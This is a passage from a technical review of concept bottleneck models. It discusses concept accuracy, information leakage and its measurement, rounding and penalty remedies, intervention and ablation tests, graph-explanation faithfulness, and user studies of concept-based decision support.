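Concept accuracy should be reported separately for each concept, because an average can hide poor accuracy on the one that matters. In the robot experiments of *Measuring What Matters*, where a known rule determines each robot's class, the simulated expert and the language model were both correct about 80% of the time when they corrected concepts. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would, but the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than guessing at whether a robot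 has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

Small errors also add up when a prediction depends on many concepts. In the same paper's other benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a board is valid only if all 27 hold. When the digits were harder to read, g was only a few percentage points less accurate on each concept, but the share of boards where it got at least one concept wrong rose from a quarter to more than half.

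Each model could pass Sudoku boards it was uncertain about to a person, but had to be 99% accurate on the rest. A standard bottleneck decided 80% of boards itself when the digits were legible and 59% when they were hard to read. An ordinary network decided fewer than 5% either way. The bottleneck's advantage is large partly because checking a Sudoku splits neatly into separate conditions, which few tasks do.

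Even an accurate g may respond to the wrong part of the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes image models that relied on the background, or still predicted a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that shows it. A builder can run the same kind of test on graphs, tables and games by opening a ring in a molecule, changing the columns that determine "debt burden" or removing the ball from a game, and then checking that the concept's value changes as it should.

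The survey also covers deliberate attacks in which a small change to the input adds or removes a predicted concept without changing the predicted class. The user then sees a false reason for the same decision. Sinha and Zhang warn that when concepts are learned without labels, examples of one class may have very different concepts even when the model classifies them well.

### When the decimals carry the answer

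Suppose a toxicity model has a single concept, "contains a ring". Every molecule in the test set contains a ring, and half are toxic. The concept predictor g outputs 0.99 for the toxic molecules and 0.51 for the harmless ones. Both values count as "yes", so concept accuracy is 100%. The output predictor f predicts "toxic" above 0.75 and is always right, even though having a ring doesn't distinguish toxic molecules from harmless ones in this test set.

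Joint training can reward this leakage. The concept loss is −ln 0.51 = 0.67 for a harmless molecule and 0.01 for a toxic one, or 0.34 on average. If g output 0.99 every time, the concept loss would be only 0.01, but f could do no better than chance, at a task loss of ln 2 = 0.69. With λ = 1, leaking therefore gives a lower total loss. A larger λ may only move g's two outputs closer together, to 0.95 and 0.99 for example, and f can still separate them with larger weights.

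*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines leakage as the information that predicted concepts ĉ add about the class y once the true concepts c are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. In the example, knowing that a molecule contains a ring leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its toxicity, and knowing g's output as well leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit. A builder can estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses on new data. A result near zero may also mean that the second classifier was too weak to find the leaked information.

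A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore use two leakage scores, one for extra information about the task and one for extra information about other concepts. If the score for "ring" also indicates a nitro group, correcting "ring" will disturb the information f receives about the nitro group.

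A low leakage score does not show that f uses the concepts. When *Measuring What Matters* applied both scores to four designs, the lowest values, 0.0017 and 0.0000, came from a model that predicts the class directly from the image until someone corrects a concept.

### Where the methods round and where they don't

The Concept Encoder Module shows people binary codes but gives f the fuzzy ones, averaged over all nodes when f classifies a whole graph. In the experiments on decision-relevant selection, f received unrounded scores whenever g predicted the concepts. In both cases, extra information can reach f as it does in the ring example. LICORICE prevents this for categorical concepts by passing on only the most likely category. Its numerical concepts, such as the angle of a pole, keep their decimals, but g is frozen, so the reward cannot train it to encode extra information in them.

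Rounding doesn't stop all leakage. If g wrongly outputs "no ring" mostly for harmless molecules, its errors still indicate the class, but they now show up as lower concept accuracy.

Two papers describe a 2021 study by Mahinpei and colleagues differently. Sinha and Zhang write that it found more leakage with yes-or-no values than with scores, while *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) cites it as evidence that scores leak. For any given g, rounding cannot add information, so yes-or-no values cannot leak more than the scores they come from.

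Rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. If g gives "obstacle ahead" a probability of 0.4, rounding changes it to "no" and a driving agent continues at full speed. With the original 0.4, f could have slowed the agent down.

### A penalty on extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the models' design. The concept loss requires each unit to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, so a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

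Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a penalty for any information in a unit that its concept does not explain. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty is proportional to

γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

where zⱼ is the raw score of concept j, tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and γ sets the strength. All molecules with a ring are thus pulled towards the same score. In the ring example, the probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 correspond to raw scores of about 0.04 and 4.6, so the squared distances are 8.8 and 2.6. If both scores were 3, the penalty would be zero and f could no longer tell the molecules apart. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences.

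To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of each image out of the concept list. They calculated how much of the uncertainty about an omitted property the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts revealed. The table shows four of their five datasets. MPI3D contains images of objects with known properties, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. The yes-or-no model rounds its concepts and also accounts for how they depend on each other.

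| Dataset | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, yes-or-no | Accuracy, strong penalty | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB birds | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On MPI3D, the standard bottleneck identified an object's shape almost perfectly from concepts that are poor predictors of shape. Most of its accuracy came from leakage, and both remedies removed that leakage. On the other datasets, rounding lowered task accuracy by one to five percentage points. The penalty hardly reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, so a builder who adds it still has to measure how much leakage remains. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on the bird dataset.

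A weaker penalty may be the better compromise. It left accuracy on the birds at 78.3%, and weak and medium penalties gave the best results when Almudévar and colleagues corrected some of the concepts. The standard model sometimes made more errors after many corrections.

The experiments use only images, but the penalty requires only concept labels, so it would also work with tabular data or reinforcement learning agents. The Concept Encoder Module has no concept labels, so it would need a different fix, such as giving f the binary codes.

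### Completeness without the leaked part

Leakage inflates completeness. In the ring example, a classifier that receives g's scores is always right, so Yeh and colleagues' formula gives a completeness of (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. With the true concept, it gives (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. A builder should therefore use true concept values, or rounded ones if no labels exist. Knab and colleagues point out that information missing from the concept list either gets lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it.

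A concept list can also be complete for the training data but incomplete for new data. In one robot experiment, the rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat. The training images showed six of ten foot shapes, and the concept list contained those six shapes instead of "pointed" and "flat". In the test, 40% of robots had one of the other four shapes, so all their foot concepts were "no". Even with every concept corrected, the bottleneck classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

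Three other designs pass f more information than the listed concepts, but they didn't solve the problem. None of them beat an ordinary network after perfect corrections. One encoded the missing property for the new shapes, but in a form that its f had not learned to use.

These benchmarks can vary the concept list, the quality and number of labels, and the type of data. The robots come as images, text or tables. The table version lists every concept with its true value, so it can test f and the choice of concepts but not g. The main experiments use images, but one smaller test used models trained directly on Sudoku digits, with some training labels flipped. With 30% flipped, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points for an ordinary network, about five for a bottleneck with a learned f, and not at all for a bottleneck whose f was the known rule. The benchmarks include no graphs or agents,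 but datasets with planted motifs can provide true concepts for graphs, and game simulators can provide them for agents.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, first author on TabCBM, argues that leakage is not always a fault. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage has to be less accurate. He calls leakage benign if it supplies the task information that the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in the part of the model that a correction replaces. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the task loss after all concepts are corrected.

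He tested the idea on the bird data with only 22 concepts and a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers. This model identified 73.3% of birds correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, with almost the same concept accuracy. Corrections improved it further. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two bottlenecks with different random starts.

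The overlap shows that the leaky model uses its main concepts in a familiar way, but those concepts may not explain most of a prediction, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The gain of almost 26 percentage points suggests that the side channel matters a lot. Verghese and colleagues also found that a loss of this kind made full correction safe, but partial corrections could still do harm.

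Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model without leakage can also give only partial explanations if its list of concepts is incomplete. Those concepts may not fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but the model's prediction depends on them alone. A builder who mainly wants accuracy and useful corrections can accept tested leakage, but a bank that must tell an applicant why the model refused a loan has a stronger reason to avoid it.

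### Entering true, false and unchanged values

An intervention test should include a control in which the builder enters the model's own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so the output should stay the same. In the ring example, rounding turns every 0.51 into 1, and accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

*Measuring What Matters* applies this control to the robots. The table shows the percentage-point change in the bottleneck models' accuracy among the robots selected for correction.

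| Source of the concepts | Own rounded predictions | True values |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Names from the training data, labels from CLIP | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Names from a language model | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 | −5.2 |

With automatically labelled concepts, correct values did about as much harm as the model's own rounded ones, so the harm came mainly from losing the decimals. The same pattern appeared in a single run on 25 bird species, where correcting every human-labelled concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, but correcting every automatically labelled one lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5%. Comparing only the uncorrected models would therefore have favoured the automatically labelled concepts.

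Setting a concept to a false value tests whether f uses it in the right direction. For example, setting "heavy debt burden" to "yes" for an applicant with few debts should raise the predicted risk. For an agent, the builder should hold the false value for a whole rollout because one changed action alters all later states. Zabounidis and colleagues did this with their robots. Results from concept combinations that never occur, such as a benzene ring in a molecule without rings, are weak evidence about normal behaviour.

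If performance improves when the concept's predicted values are replaced with true ones, drops when they are replaced with false ones, and stays the same when they are rounded, then f uses the concept roughly as its name suggests. This doesn't show that g recognises the concept, because the test bypasses g. It also doesn't show that the concept causes the outcome in the world.

### Removing one concept

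To test whether the current f depends on a concept, a builder can remove the concept by replacing its value with the average over the data. Retraining f without the concept tests whether the task requires it. If two concepts are near duplicates, removing either one may change nothing, so the builder should also remove them together. The ablations in *Prism* replaced the agent's move instead of the concept's value, so they measured how much good play matters in a group of positions.

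A concept can be worth keeping even if removing it does no harm to accuracy, because a person's corrections may help most on concepts that g predicts badly. In the robot benchmark, the researchers forced the weight of "has knees" to zero. Accuracy without corrections rose, because g could only guess at this concept. But correcting every concept now gained only one to two percentage points instead of about eight, and with those corrections the model was less accurate than before the change.

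### Removing part of a graph

For a graph, the builder can also remove the atoms or edges behind a concept. This tests g and f together, and it suits networks that produce an explanatory subgraph as part of their prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary. It is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph leaves the prediction alone, and necessary if changing the explanation alters the prediction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

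faithfulness = 2 × sufficiency × necessity / (sufficiency + necessity).

Suppose a network predicts "toxic" whenever a molecule contains a nitro group, and one molecule contains two. An explanation that highlights one group gets a sufficiency score of 1. But deleting that group doesn't change the prediction, because the other group remains, so the necessity score is 0 and so is the overall score. The paper proves that the smallest possible explanations can score zero on some tasks. In this example, the one-group explanation is true but omits another cause of the same prediction, and an explanation that highlighted both groups would pass.

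*Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) tests explanations of a whole class by masking the contribution of the important subgraphs inside the network. It measures how much the predictions change without these subgraphs and how much they change with only them, then subtracts the second change from the first. For example, changes of 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 0.5. Higher scores are better.

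A high score shows that the network relies on the subgraph, but not that people have labeled it correctly. The test can also mislead when deleting atoms leaves a fragment unlike anything in the training data, just as hiding a paddle in Pong creates unfamiliar images.

### Whether people decide better

A model can pass all these tests and still not help anyone. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 people in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 distinguished two species of sparrow by features such as a striped chest. Each participant judged ten items with one of four levels of support. The models used six concepts, and the researchers chose the items so that each model was right on eight of the ten.

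| Support | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class | 81% | 79% |
| Predicted class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Predicted class and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Concepts helped compared with no support, but the overall gain over showing only the predicted class was not statistically significant in either study. People who saw concepts were only two to three percentage points more accurate than the model alone. The clearest benefit was on emails the model misjudged, where people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the predicted class.

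About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Without them, accuracy in the editable group on the birds was 86%, significantly above the 79% for the predicted class alone. The people who did edit may have been more motivated, although excluding those who didn't made no difference on the emails. Participants changed 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the correct ones. On the emails, where the concepts are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Simulations in which an expert corrects every concept therefore overstate how much people will correct.

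Outside images and emails, the evidence is more limited. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Das and colleagues in which concept-based explanations improved people's play in two games, with 15 participants per condition. The study measured how well people played afterwards without help, so it tested the explanations as training. In a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues, 13 people per condition used a concept bottleneck for Blackjack. Editing concepts seemed to help when the model was inaccurate, but the study had no group without support.

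None of these studies asked a chemist to judge a molecule or a doctor to judge a row of blood values. The four levels of support would apply directly to such tests, but finding enough experts would be hard. The bird study had 342 people and could not establish a difference of four percentage points, so a trial with 20 chemists could detect only a very large benefit.
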